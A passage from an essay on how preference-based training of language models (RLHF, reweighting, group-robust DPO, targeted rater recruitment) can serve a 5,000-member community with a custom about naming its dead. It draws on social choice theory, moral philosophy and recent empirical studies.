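One test of a satisfaction floor used 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment Dataset and treated each person as a separate party. RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising average satisfaction each left some raters worse off than a random model would have. With the floor, no rater fell below the limit, but average satisfaction dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the drop. Each party made up only 0.04 percent of the raters, so this is one of the few tests of protection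 for a very small party, although all of these parties were already in the data.

The floor might still fail to protect the 5,000, because it applies to a person's average satisfaction over all prompts. If a member gets good answers about cooking every day, her average can be well above zero even if every death notice offends her. The test also described each rater's preferences along only 15 dimensions, and a custom about the names of the dead is unlikely to be one of them.

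A developer who knew about the custom could set a separate floor for death notices. But if everyone else firmly wanted the name included, they would be entitled to a floor as well. If the floor is that each group does no worse than under a random choice, the community needs at least half the notices to omit the name and everyone else needs at least half to include it. Exactly half would then have to include it, which gives 5,000 people as much say over the world's death notices as 8.2 billion. A lower floor would allow more notices to include the name but protect the community less, and no theorem determines the right level.

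Floors also encourage manipulation, since people gain weight by appearing to be harmed. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive a rule with the opposite aim, which reduces a person's weight to limit how much including that person's preferences harms everyone else. In their data, including the people whom the floor protected also harmed everyone else, so a developer who adopted the second rule could silence the people whom the first was meant to help.

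### Sen's paradox and personal spheres

Another approach is to take some decisions out of the vote. The economist Amartya Sen argued, for example, that society should let a person have pink walls at home even if most people would prefer white ones. Mishra uses the term "protected domain" for the pairs of options on which one person's preference should be decisive. How the model writes to our rater looks like a good candidate for the rater's protected domain.

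Sen proved in 1970 that even this modest idea can clash with unanimity. No rule can work for every possible set of preferences, give at least two people a protected choice each, and never select an option when everyone prefers some other one. Mishra illustrates the theorem with three statements about a political party, but the rankings given there don't actually conflict, because the second statement meets every condition. The death notice gives a working example. A member and an outsider each receive a copy, and there are three possibilities:

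- **Neither:** no copy contains the name.
- **Hers:** only the member's copy contains it.
- **His:** only the outsider's copy contains it.

The member ranks "neither" first. If somebody must see the name, she would rather see it herself than have an outsider read it, so she ranks "hers" second and "his" last. The outsider thinks the custom harms her, and he ranks "hers" first, "his" second and "neither" last.

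"Neither" and "hers" differ only in her copy, so her preference decides between them and rules out "hers". "Neither" and "his" differ only in his copy, so his preference rules out "neither". That leaves "his", but both of them prefer "hers" to "his", so every option is ruled out.

Mishra concludes that a model trained by RLHF can't respect everyone's private preferences, and that developers should build models for particular groups instead. The theorem shows only that no rule works for every possible set of preferences, not that every real population produces a conflict. The contradiction in the example arises because each person cares about what the other reads. If both cared only about their own copies, the model could leave the name out of hers and put it in his, and nobody would have reason to object.

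A protected sphere is therefore the only one of these guarantees that gives the 5,000 their full preference without taking anything from people who care only about their own answers. But someone has to decide what is private, and a faction could claim that abusive or dangerous answers are its private matter too. When two people care about each other's answers, respecting both spheres can produce a result that both like less than another one. The sphere also covers only the notice that a member receives. The community's request that nobody anywhere learn the names of its dead concerns what other people read, so it would conflict with those people's protected spheres.

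## Is it wrong for a very small community to count for so little?

Under a proportional rule, the community's 5,000 members get one part in 1.64 million of the total weight. Giving them more requires somebody to decide that they deserve more, which is a moral question. The community could object that its members had almost no say in how the model behaves, or that the model treats them badly. Either complaint can be true without the other.

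### Equal weight for everyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up everyone's preferences, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose each person's preferences are consistent enough, even over gambles, for a number called a utility to measure how much that person wants each outcome $x$. Suppose too that the developer's choices are just as consistent, that everybody has the same beliefs about how likely things are, and that the developer prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Harsanyi proved that the developer must then be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities:

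$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To set them, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing how to arrange society without knowing who she would be in it. If she thinks she has an equal chance of being anyone, and neither seeks nor avoids risk, she will weight everyone equally.

On this view, small groups rightly carry little weight, but strong preferences count for more than weak ones. If a worldwide rule against naming the community's dead made each of 8.2 billion outsiders worse off, each member would have to gain 1.64 million times as much as each outsider lost to justify it. But most outsiders would never notice the rule, because it would cover only about forty names at a time. If 20,000 people a year wanted to know one of those names, each member would need to gain only four times as much as each of those people lost. A pooled reward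 model can't make this calculation, partly because it is trained on the choices of raters who will never need any of the names.

A member's wish about her own notices is a much easier case. Meeting it takes nothing away from other users, so the total goes up however few members there are. The only extra work is the developer's, who has to find out about the custom. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly argues that personalised models give users with minority preferences better answers without making other users' answers worse. So giving her the majority's notice is wrong even under equal weighting, which offers small groups very little.

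Critics doubt that anyone can compare utilities between people. It is unclear, for example, how a developer would establish that a breach of mourning is four times as bad as not finding out a name. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are clear, such as between one person's discomfort in a mask and another's severe illness. But they argue that every such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't supply.

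### Equal votes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decision without appealing to total welfare. His main target is the power of courts to strike down laws. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that people who all take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights require, and that equal respect means giving each of them an equal voice in the decision. Handing the question to experts doesn't remove the disagreement, since judges disagree too and, as Waldron (2014) points out in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, settle their disagreements by majority vote.

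The political theorist Charles Beitz objected that this takes too narrow a view of equal respect, which should also cover what a decision does to people. Waldron answers that people disagree about that too, so they still need a fair way to decide. Eisgruber (2002) discusses the exchange in *Democracy and Disagreement* and thinks Waldron is wrong to infer from disagreement alone that governments must be neutral.

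Even if Waldron is right, his argument does little to justify a pooled reward model. He has in mind a society with working elections, whereas in feedback training company staff choose the voters, the questions and the possible answers. A community that they never asked has not been outvoted. Majority decision is also meant for matters where people disagree but need a common decision. They may need one about whether a model names the dead in reports of a ferry accident, but not about how a single member's notice reads.

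Waldron also distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about. Talk of a tyranny of the majority makes most sense when the two groups are the same. The 5,000 would belong to both, because they would lose a vote about their own mourning.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, thinks a group can have a grievance even when everyone has an equal vote and the majority means well. His reason is that people have an interest in living in a world that makes sense to them, and in correcting other people's blind spots about their lives. A persistent minority can do neither, because it never wins. One objection is that some groups deserve to lose every time, such as one that keeps proposing to take away its neighbours' rights. A defender of Christiano can reply that the grievance depends on which interests the group keeps failing to advance, and that nobody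 has a legitimate interest in dominating others.

This argument may not apply to the 5,000. If every request to a model counts the same, they mostly get their way, because few requests concern the dead. But if requests are weighted by how much they matter to the people making them, a group that always loses on death and mourning looks much more like a persistent minority.

### Priority to the worst off

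Like Harsanyi, John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, but he reached a different conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the choosers don't know how likely they are to end up in any position, so they make the worst position as good as possible. After securing equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, they allow inequalities in wealth and power only if these benefit the people with least.

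Harsanyi thought Rawls's principle was much too cautious. He argued that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a good job in another city because the flight there might crash. Rawls replied that his principle was meant for a society's basic institutions, where the choosers' whole lives are at stake and they can't try again, rather than for everyday gambles.

The principle may not favour the 5,000. The maximin rule for choosing answers is based on how satisfied people are, but Rawls compared what he called primary goods, which include income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect. A prosperous community whose death notices come out wrong is not among the worst off by that measure. The community has a better argument based on self-respect. If schools, employers and public offices all write with models that don't reflect the community's mourning customs,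 its members may come to feel that their way of life has no standing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss ways to give some people priority when choosing raters. A developer could recruit the people an answer is most likely to harm, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Even someone who rejects Rawls might support recruiting those most at risk, because they often know more about the harm than anyone else.

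### Can trivial benefits outweigh a grave loss?

Adding up everyone's gains and losses allows a tiny benefit to enough people to outweigh a serious loss to a few. Suppose a rule against naming the community's dead took one second a year from each of the other 8.2 billion people. Together they would lose about 260 years. Addition would then justify the rule only if each of the community's 5,000 members gained the equivalent of about 19 days a year from it.

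Taurek (1977) rejects this kind of addition in *Should the numbers count?* He argues that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. In his main example, which Lawlor (2006) discusses in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, David needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug, while five other people need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. On the usual reading of Taurek, the fair thing is to toss a coin, so that everyone has an equal chance. If the same reasoning applied to a conflict over names in which both sides had a serious claim, the 5,000 would get their way half the time instead of one time in 1.64 million.

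Few philosophers dismiss numbers entirely. Derek Parfit argued that because each person's life matters equally, five lives matter more than one. In *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, Sanders (1988) argues that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive. *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) notes that even many philosophers who reject adding up welfare think scepticism about numbers goes too far.

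T. M. Scanlon takes a position between these two in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and compares people's objections one at a time. In his example, a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his. Similarly, nobody who loses a second a year has as strong a complaint as a widow who keeps seeing her husband's name while she mourns him.

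Small burdens might still add up if every community got its own rule. With one rule for each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, each taking a second of everyone's time per year, everyone would lose nearly two hours a year. Scanlon's method can account for this because all the time a person loses counts toward that person's own complaint.

Scanlon's method has more trouble when the losses are similar. Comparing David with each of the five in turn gives five ties, and Scanlon lets the additional people break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that this brings in the combined claims of a group, which the method was supposed to exclude.

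In the ferry accident, the size of the community may matter little. The drowned man's parents want his name in every account, and their complaint is grave too. Most of the 5,000 may hardly have known him, so the strongest objections are probably his widow's on one side and his parents' on the other. Comparing individuals' objections therefore does not automatically favor the community over the two parents.

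### Rights for groups

Kymlicka (1998) argues in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that a state can make a people powerless without violating any member's individual rights. It can encourage settlers to move in until the people are outnumbered in their homeland. It can redraw internal boundaries, as France did when it divided the historical regions of the Basques and Bretons after the Revolution. Or it can run schools, courts and offices only in the majority's language. Everyone can still vote, but the people have become what Kymlicka calls a "permanent minority".

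Majorities rarely ask for group rights because they already have what those rights would give them. To show this, Kymlicka imagines the United Nations voting democratically to merge all the countries of the Americas into one Spanish-speaking state. English-speaking Canadians and Americans would refuse, even if the vote were fair. A worldwide rater pool puts the 5,000 in a similar position, because even a perfectly representative pool would let the rest of the world decide how a model writes about the community's dead.

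Kymlicka therefore supports rights for particular peoples, including self-government, guaranteed representation and vetoes over matters that directly affect their cultural survival. An equal vote can be a poor substitute for these rights. Before 1960, Canada gave Indigenous people the vote only if they renounced their legal status as Indians. They had to give up their claim to their own political institutions for a vote with which they had no real hope of changing anything. A member of a very small community who joins a rater pool doesn't have to give up anything comparable, but she too gets a vote in a process that other people control.

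However, Kymlicka is writing about states, and a language model isn't one. A member who dislikes the model's notice can write her own. But the comparison becomes stronger as models write more of what people read. Kymlicka argues that languages rarely survive for long in the modern world unless people use them in public life. A custom about names could fade in the same way if most of the notices the community reads ignore it.

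Kukathas (2001) rejects rights of this kind in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* He argues that groups form, change and disappear, and that they matter only because they are important to the well-being of individuals. A culture has no right to survive, and its members can't demand subsidies or exemptions from the law in its name. But outsiders have no right to reform it either, as long as its members accept its ways and are free to leave. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer owes the 5,000 no special rule and should not use its models to talk them out of the custom.

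Kymlicka's work suggests a reply. A government can't always leave a culture alone, because it has to use some language, and the language it chooses will benefit. A model that writes death notices likewise has to either include the name or leave it out. Kukathas's strongest point against Kymlicka is his fear that an authority strong enough to protect groups will also be strong enough to remake them. He cites the Australian governments that thought they were helping when they took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families. This fear is also a reason to object to one company setting a single standard for everyone, whether or not it consults the 5,000.

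### Members with less power

A community's stated preferences may be those of only its most powerful members. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) points out that most cultures give men control over women, and much of this happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. She describes an Iraqi immigrant in the United States who arranged marriages for his daughters, aged 13 and 14, to men in their late twenties. The authorities found out only because one girl ran away and the father asked the police to find her. Kymlicka argues that self-respect depends on belonging to a secure culture. Okin replies that it depends at least as much on a person's place within the culture.

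Suppose a widow in the community wants to write her husband's name, but the elders tell the developer that nobody does this. If the developer then applies the custom to everyone in the community, she loses an option she had before. In trying to protect a minority, the developer would have overridden her preference, which is rarer than the custom.

Kymlicka answers that self-governing minorities need institutions that protect members' individual rights. He also generally limits group rights to groups that don't discriminate against their own members. Okin replies that practically no culture, majority or minority, would pass that test if it covered life at home. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, describes this dispute as less about philosophy than about how common and serious such conflicts are.

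Kukathas concedes more, accepting that elites will usually dominate and that many people comply because of how they grew up. But he thinks the same elites, or others like them, would take control of any higher authority with the power to correct this. He adds that dismissing women's acceptance of a custom as inauthentic also denies them a voice.

Opting out can be easier with a language model than in the societies these philosophers discuss. If leaving out the name is only a default, the widow can ask for a notice that includes it, without leaving her community or going to court. This helps her only if she has a private account and nobody checks what she writes. She would lose the option if community leaders could lock the setting.

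Consulting more members also raises the problem of who picks them. Okin proposed that younger women should take part in negotiations over group rights, since older women often help to enforce the rules. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objects that this sounds a little like "divide and rule". A developer that chose which dissenters to hear would invite the same objection. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a more modest use of group labels, which is to identify the people for whom a developer should check a model's performance, without assuming that they all hold the same view.

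### Which groups have a claim?

Any 5,000 people can call themselves a group, whether they are fans who want no model to reveal the ending of a series or strangers who share a surname. If small size alone entitled a group to extra weight, all of these groups would qualify, and so would every smaller group within them.

A community does not suffer injustice just because it is small. In *Minoritization and Group-Based Injustice*, Armstrong gives the example of Americans who move to Sweden, who are a cultural minority but don't suffer injustice as one. A group also doesn't have to be small to face group-based injustice. Women can face it, for example.

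Kymlicka gives the strongest claims to national minorities, groups that had their own territory, language and institutions before a larger state absorbed them, usually against their will. This would cover many Indigenous peoples but not the fans. It would also give a family that emigrated less protection than the relatives who stayed behind, although the wrong notice might hurt both equally. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* rejects Kymlicka's theory after testing it against liberal principles of freedom and equality.

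Part of the difficulty comes from giving the claim to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* explains that some theorists give a group its own moral status, while others think its members hold the right jointly. Both views need a way to decide which groups qualify. Scanlon's approach can mostly avoid this, because it starts from what a notice does to one mourner. Her complaint would be just as serious if only five people kept the custom. Membership still matters as evidence, because when thousands of people have kept a custom for generations, a developer has good reason to believe that breaking it hurts them.

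Whether a claim succeeds also depends on what it requires of other people. The political theorist Jacob Levy classifies the rights that cultural groups demand, and two of his categories fit the community's preferences. A member who wants a notice that leaves out the name is asking for something like an exemption from the usual practice. A request that nobody name the community's dead is what Levy calls an external rule, because it restricts outsiders, as Quebec's limits on the use of English do. External rules need a stronger justification because the people they restrict never accepted the custom.

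### When a small group's preferences would harm others

Suppose another group of 5,000 wants models to tell everyone that a neighbouring people are thieves. Its members may feel as strongly about this as the mourners do about names, so intensity alone can't distinguish the two groups.

Harsanyi gave no weight to preferences that come from malice, envy or sadism. This excludes the slander, but somebody then has to judge preferences before adding them up. A stricter filter would count only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life and leave out how others fare. That might exclude too much, because the community's request that strangers abroad not read the names of its dead is largely about other people. To pass this filter, the request would have to be restated as a claim about the members' own lives, for example that names published abroad soon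 reach their phones.

Scanlon's method rules out the slander without a filter, because the neighbours' complaint is far stronger than that of the people who want to insult them. Kukathas would tolerate much that a group does among its own members, but he doesn't accept culture as a defence for crimes or other legal wrongs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar result from the idea that a good assistant serves its user's values but may refuse to harm other people directly.

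A harmless custom can also become harmful. If a man dies of a dangerous infection, health workers may need to name him to find the people he met. An absolute rule against naming him could lead to more deaths, so even a strong protection for the custom would need exceptions.

A test for harm should apply to everyone's preferences, not only to rare ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice some forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

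### Are preferences the right thing to count?

So far the dispute has mostly been about how much weight to give people's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a rater's choice expresses the right kind of preference. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, even if they would think such a model wrong after considering the law and the stories' authors. Adding up the answers would measure enjoyment but not what people think is right.

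In ordinary feedback training, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the raters' choices as evidence about a standard, not as votes for what they want for themselves. If the question is whether a notice is respectful to this family, our rater knows something the other raters don't. A thousand people who have never heard of the custom provide almost no evidence against her, just as a thousand people who can't read Tibetan provide none about a Tibetan spelling mistake.

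Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align models with standards that suit the models' roles, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. A good human writer of death notices would ask the family about names and customs. A model that followed the same standard would serve the 5,000 without anyone having to calculate how much weight to give them, and it would also serve a family of four with a custom of its own.

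The approach depends on who negotiates, and a very small community might have no representative and little to offer in a bargain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where no real agreement exists, developers could use standards that people would hypothetically accept. But someone has to imagine what the 5,000 would accept, and that person may never have heard of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also require fair conditions for agreement, and they favour standards that developers can justify to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This protects a weak party better than bargaining alone.

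Counting interests has a different danger, which is that outsiders can misjudge them. An outsider who thinks openly naming the dead helps people grieve might conclude that a custom against naming them is bad for the community's members. The members' own preferences are a check on this kind of mistake. Preferences may not be the final standard, but a developer who overrides them needs a better reason than a theory about what is good for other people.

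### A say or a good result

Two imaginary cases separate the complaint about influence from the one about results. In one, a developer never consults the community but serves its members perfectly. In the other, every member has an equal say in how the model behaves, but the community loses and gets the wrong notices. The table shows what each theory seems to imply.

| Theory | No say, good result | Equal say, bad result |
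|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting (Harsanyi) | No objection | Objection if another policy would give more total satisfaction |
| Majority decision (Waldron) | Objection if the matter needs a common decision | No objection to the procedure if the matter needs a common decision |
| Persistent minorities (Christiano) | Objection | Objection if the group keeps losing on what matters most to it |
| Priority to the worst off (Rawls) | Little objection, unless having no say damages self-respect | Objection if members are among the worst off |
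| Comparing complaints (Scanlon) | Objection only if members could reasonably insist on a say | Objection if a member's complaint is the strongest |
| Group rights (Kymlicka) | Objection if the matter is central to the culture | Objection if the group needed more than an equal say |
| Toleration (Kukathas) | Objection to the developer's power, not to the lack of votes | No objection if members can still live by the custom |

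In both cases, Okin would ask which members of the community the developer served and which members had a say. None of these theories implies that a group should have more than its share of influence merely because it is small. Under the theories in which low influence is objectionable in itself, the reason is either that the decision binds people who had no equal part in making it or that it concerns something they should decide for themselves.

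People who care only about results still have a practical reason to want the community to have a say. If its members began naming their dead after six months instead of a year, a developer who never asked them would still leave the names out for a year.

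## Can reweighting or targeted collection restore small groups?

To make the 5,000 count for more, a developer could give more weight to the comparisons members have already made or collect more comparisons from the community. Neither change requires redesigning feedback training.

### How survey weights work

Survey researchers routinely correct samples that contain too many people of one kind. If a group makes up a share $q_g$ of the population and a share $p_g$ of the sample, each of its members gets the weight

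$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

With reweighting, if people over 65 are 10 percent of the population but 5 percent of the raters, each of those raters counts twice. In feedback training, the weight multiplies a comparison's term in the loss, so a group's influence depends on its share of the total weight rather than its share of the comparisons.

Applied strictly, this correction would hurt the community. Three members in a pool of 1,000 are 0.3 percent of the raters, but the community is only 0.00006 percent of the world's population, so the formula would cut each member's weight to about one five-thousandth of the normal amount. Survey weights give each group influence in proportion to its population, which leaves this community with practically none. A developer who wants to give it more influence needs another reason, such as one of the moral arguments for protecting small groups.

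Reweighting can't help a group with no raters, and random recruitment would almost always leave the community with none. The formula would then divide by zero, and any other weight would have no comparisons to apply to. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, a study of how well survey samples match the world's population, Hadfield and Konya (2026) likewise treat empty categories as gaps that weighting can't correct.

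### Three raters with a tenth of the weight

Suppose three of 1,000 raters belong to the community, and the developer gives them 10 percent of the total weight. Each of them now counts as much as 37 other raters. Uneven weights make an average less reliable because it depends more heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{\frac{0.1^2}{3} + \frac{0.9^2}{997}} \approx 241$$

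The 1,000 raters now give an average only as precise as 241 equally weighted raters would, and the typical chance error doubles. Ordinary corrections can also greatly reduce precision. Hadfield and Konya examined Global Dialogues, a survey about AI that reaches about 1,000 people per round in 50 to 70 countries. After they corrected for country, gender and age, an average round was only as precise as a survey of 189 equally weighted people. The uneven weights removed about two-thirds of the precision, and the rest of the loss came from respondents who fell outside the population categories.

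The extra weight helps if other people are indifferent to the custom. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to include or omit the name, and the penalty is as weak as in the earlier examples (a weight of 0.1, so that policy training multiplies the score gap by 10). The trained model would then omit the name 88 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent without the extra weight. If everyone else prefers the notice with the name, the extra weight lowers the odds against the community's preference from 2.7 billion to one to 3.8 million to one, so its members would still almost never see the notice they want.

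The drawback is that a tenth of the standard depends on three people. If each of them picks the notice she really prefers 90 percent of the time, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of them picks the other notice by mistake on a given pair. One mistake moves the weighted win rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points without the weights.

Asking the three raters the same question repeatedly would reduce these slips, but it would not make the raters typical of the community. If 20 percent of the members would rather use the names of their dead, there is a 10 percent chance that at least two of the three raters feel that way. The weights would then push the model towards naming the dead on the community's behalf. Three siblings would provide even less information than three strangers. If the correlation between their choices were 0.5, they would provide only as much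 information as one and a half independent people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that nobody has directly measured how strongly raters' choices are correlated in RLHF.

Heavy weights also make manipulation easier. In an unweighted pool of 1,000 raters, someone would have to add 111 fake accounts to control a tenth of the comparisons. If the developer reserves a tenth of the weight for the community and no real member has joined, three people who falsely claim to belong would control that entire tenth. One impostor alongside the three real members would count as much as 28 ordinary raters. The developer could ask for proof of membership, but would then have to collect more personal information.

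Weighting requires a record of who belongs to the community, which is already sensitive information. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) describes MultiPref, with 227 raters, as one of the few public preference datasets that identify individual raters. Deleting the group labels before sharing the data wouldn't hide the three members, because their weights would identify them. In a community of 5,000, a neighbour might recognise a rater from her age and sex, and could then see which notices she chose. A widow who wants to write her husband's name would have good reason not to take part, or to choose what the elders expect.

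### Recruiting more members

Most of these problems shrink if more members take part. Oversampling, as survey researchers call it, means deliberately recruiting more people from a group than its share of the population would justify. In the table, the community's weight stays at 10 percent and only the number of members among the 1,000 raters changes. The last column assumes that 20 percent of the community would rather use the names and that the developer picks members at random.

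| Members among 1,000 raters | Weight of each, relative to another rater | Effective sample size | Chance that most of these members prefer to use the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 241 | 10% |
| 10 | 11 | 550 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 2.1 | 950 | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | under 0.001% |

In machine learning, oversampling often means copying the same examples several times. Copying the three members' comparisons 37 times has the same effect as giving them a weight of 37, and it provides no new information about the community.

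Fifty members would be enough for most purposes, but that is 1% of the community, and the developer would have to approach them directly. Those who agree may be younger or more comfortable in English than other members, and weighting by age and sex would not necessarily correct for this. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which adjusting for region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error, because people within each category still differed.

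It would also be hard to reserve places for every community. Reserving 50 for each of the world's roughly 7,000 language communities would take 350,000 raters, roughly a hundred times as many as the Community Alignment Dataset has. Hadfield and Konya suggest square-root weighting as a compromise for survey design, but if the rest of the world formed 100 equal groups, it would give the community only 0.08 of a place in a pool of 1,000.

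### Letting the loss set the weights

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a developer can let the training process raise the weight of whichever group the model fits worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this idea to DPO. At each step, their algorithm draws a comparison and increases the weight of the group it came from, by more if the loss is high. It then rescales all the weights to add up to one and uses them to update the model. The aim is the policy with the lowest loss for its worst-off group:

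$$\min_{\pi} \max_{g} L_g(\pi)$$

In simulations with two groups, the method tested by Ramesh and colleagues gave the worst-off group a lower loss than ordinary training did. It also did better than weights based only on group size, especially when one group's preferences were both rarer and harder to learn. The researchers then trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Accuracy improved for the worst-served group. But the training data treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so minorities within a country had no influence.

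The rule ignores group size, so in a pooled reward model it could give the community as much weight as the majority. In the earlier example with an opposed majority, the worst-off group's loss is lowest when the two notices score equally, which requires each side to have half the weight. If three members supplied the community's half, the effective sample size would fall to 12. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this conflict by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group.

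A group can also have a high loss because its choices are inconsistent, rather than because the model serves it badly. If a group picks at random, the loss can't fall below 0.69 whatever the model learns, while for a group that agrees 90 percent of the time it can fall to 0.33. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the random group even though this couldn't lower its loss. Some methods work without group labels and give more weight to individual examples with a high loss. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that these can concentrate on outliers and noisy data.

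More recent results on preference data are encouraging for groups of moderate size. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Bradley–Terry training with a reweighted version on two benchmarks. The overall averages imply that the minority made up about 15 percent of the test data in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
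| Personal-LLM | Ordinary | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| Personal-LLM | Reweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| DSP | Ordinary | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| DSP | Reweighted | 72.7% | 76.4% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that reweighting tends to help minorities at the majority's expense. That happened on DSP, where the majority lost 2.4 points and the minority gained 41, but on Personal-LLM both groups gained. The benchmarks test personalised reward models, which can use a person's earlier choices as well as the two answers being compared. With that information, a model can score the same answer differently for each group, which may be why the majority lost so little.

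Some weighting schemes hurt the group they are supposed to help. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated programs that flag people who have a condition such as an illness. They used a standard weighting method that makes the condition look equally common in every group. When the condition was actually more common in a minority of 20 percent, the share of the minority's cases that the programs missed rose by 6 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal the harm. The simulations did not involve preferences, but applying the same method to death notices would make the community seem to choose the name-free notice as often as everyone else, removing the difference the developer wanted to preserve.

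### Deciding whom to ask

Many developers now save money by using AI models in place of human raters. A model is given a description of a person and predicts which of two answers that person would choose. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so a developer with a limited budget for human judgements has to decide whose predicted choices to replace with real ones.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a method for this called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition. Each person $i$ has a score $U_i$, which is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them in the training data. A real label counts as having no error. The method tries to maximise

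$$J = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

Here $w_i$ is a fixed priority that the developer chooses, and $\rho$ controls how much extra attention goes to people with low scores. At $\rho = 1$ everyone's improvements count alike, apart from the fixed priorities. The value of asking person $i$ about one comparison is roughly proportional to

$$(\text{expected error removed}) \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

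In the main setting, $\rho$ is −5 and a chosen target group gets double priority. A person with a score of 0.77 gets about 26 percent more priority than someone with a score of 0.82. The developer's choice of target group therefore affects priority more than a typical difference in how well the AI predicts people.

Nobody knows the true error before asking, so the method estimates it from the predictions of three larger models. It then picks the most valuable comparison, updates that person's score, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that the method maximises the estimated value of $J$, though the accuracy of the error estimates limits how good the result can be.

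Ding and colleagues tested the method on four collections of 67 to 77 personas (written descriptions of imaginary people), with about 615 comparisons each. In these tests, the paper treats the dataset's labels as human, but the dataset's creators had used a model to produce them. The target group was a random tenth of the personas, six or seven of them, rather than a group with shared norms. The researchers then used DPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the persona's description in its prompt.

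Models trained only on the AI's predictions scored 1.4 to 1.9 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than models trained only on the dataset's labels. Using the dataset's labels for the 20 percent of examples that the method selected recovered 75 to 86 percent of that gap, while using them for a random 20 percent recovered roughly 36 to 43 percent. With a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was more than six points and the method recovered 28 to 33 percent of it, which was a smaller share but a larger absolute gain.

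The researchers also used survey answers from 3,130 real Americans, but only to test which answers to collect, not to train a model. The small model's initial predictions scored 42 to 44 points on average, and 23 to 26 for the worst-predicted tenth of people. It would have scored at least 60 by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, so it was often confidently wrong. AI stand-ins may therefore be much less reliable for real people than for invented ones.

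For the 5,000, the method can fail because its error estimate can be far too low. Suppose the small model and the three larger ones all give a 95 percent chance that a member will choose the notice with the name, because none of them has information about the custom. The estimated error is then 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a question on which the models are evenly split. If she would really choose the name-free notice, the true error is 0.90. The method would still collect answers to other questions, even if her priority were doubled. It would work much better if her description mentioned the custom and the larger models correctly predicted its effect on her choice, but then somebody would already have told the developer what to ask about.

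### Accuracy and influence

A group's weight combines decisions about how accurately the developer should learn what the group wants and how much that preference should affect the model. Survey researchers often separate the two. They oversample a small group to learn about it in detail, then reduce its weight to its population share when they calculate a national average. A developer who did the same with fifty members of the community would know a lot about the custom but give it almost no influence. Giving three members a tenth of the total weight would instead give the custom considerable influence when the developer knows little about it.

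Collecting more labels from a small group doesn't guarantee that the finished model will be more accurate for that group. In one test, Ding and colleagues doubled the target group's priority without giving extra attention to people with low scores. The group made up a tenth of the personas but then received more than a third of the labels, and the quality of its training labels rose by 9 to 10 points. After training, the model's predictions for the group were about 0.1 points worse in both of the collections the researchers checked. That difference is too small to show harm, but the improvement in the labels clearly didn't produce a similar improvement in the model's predictions.

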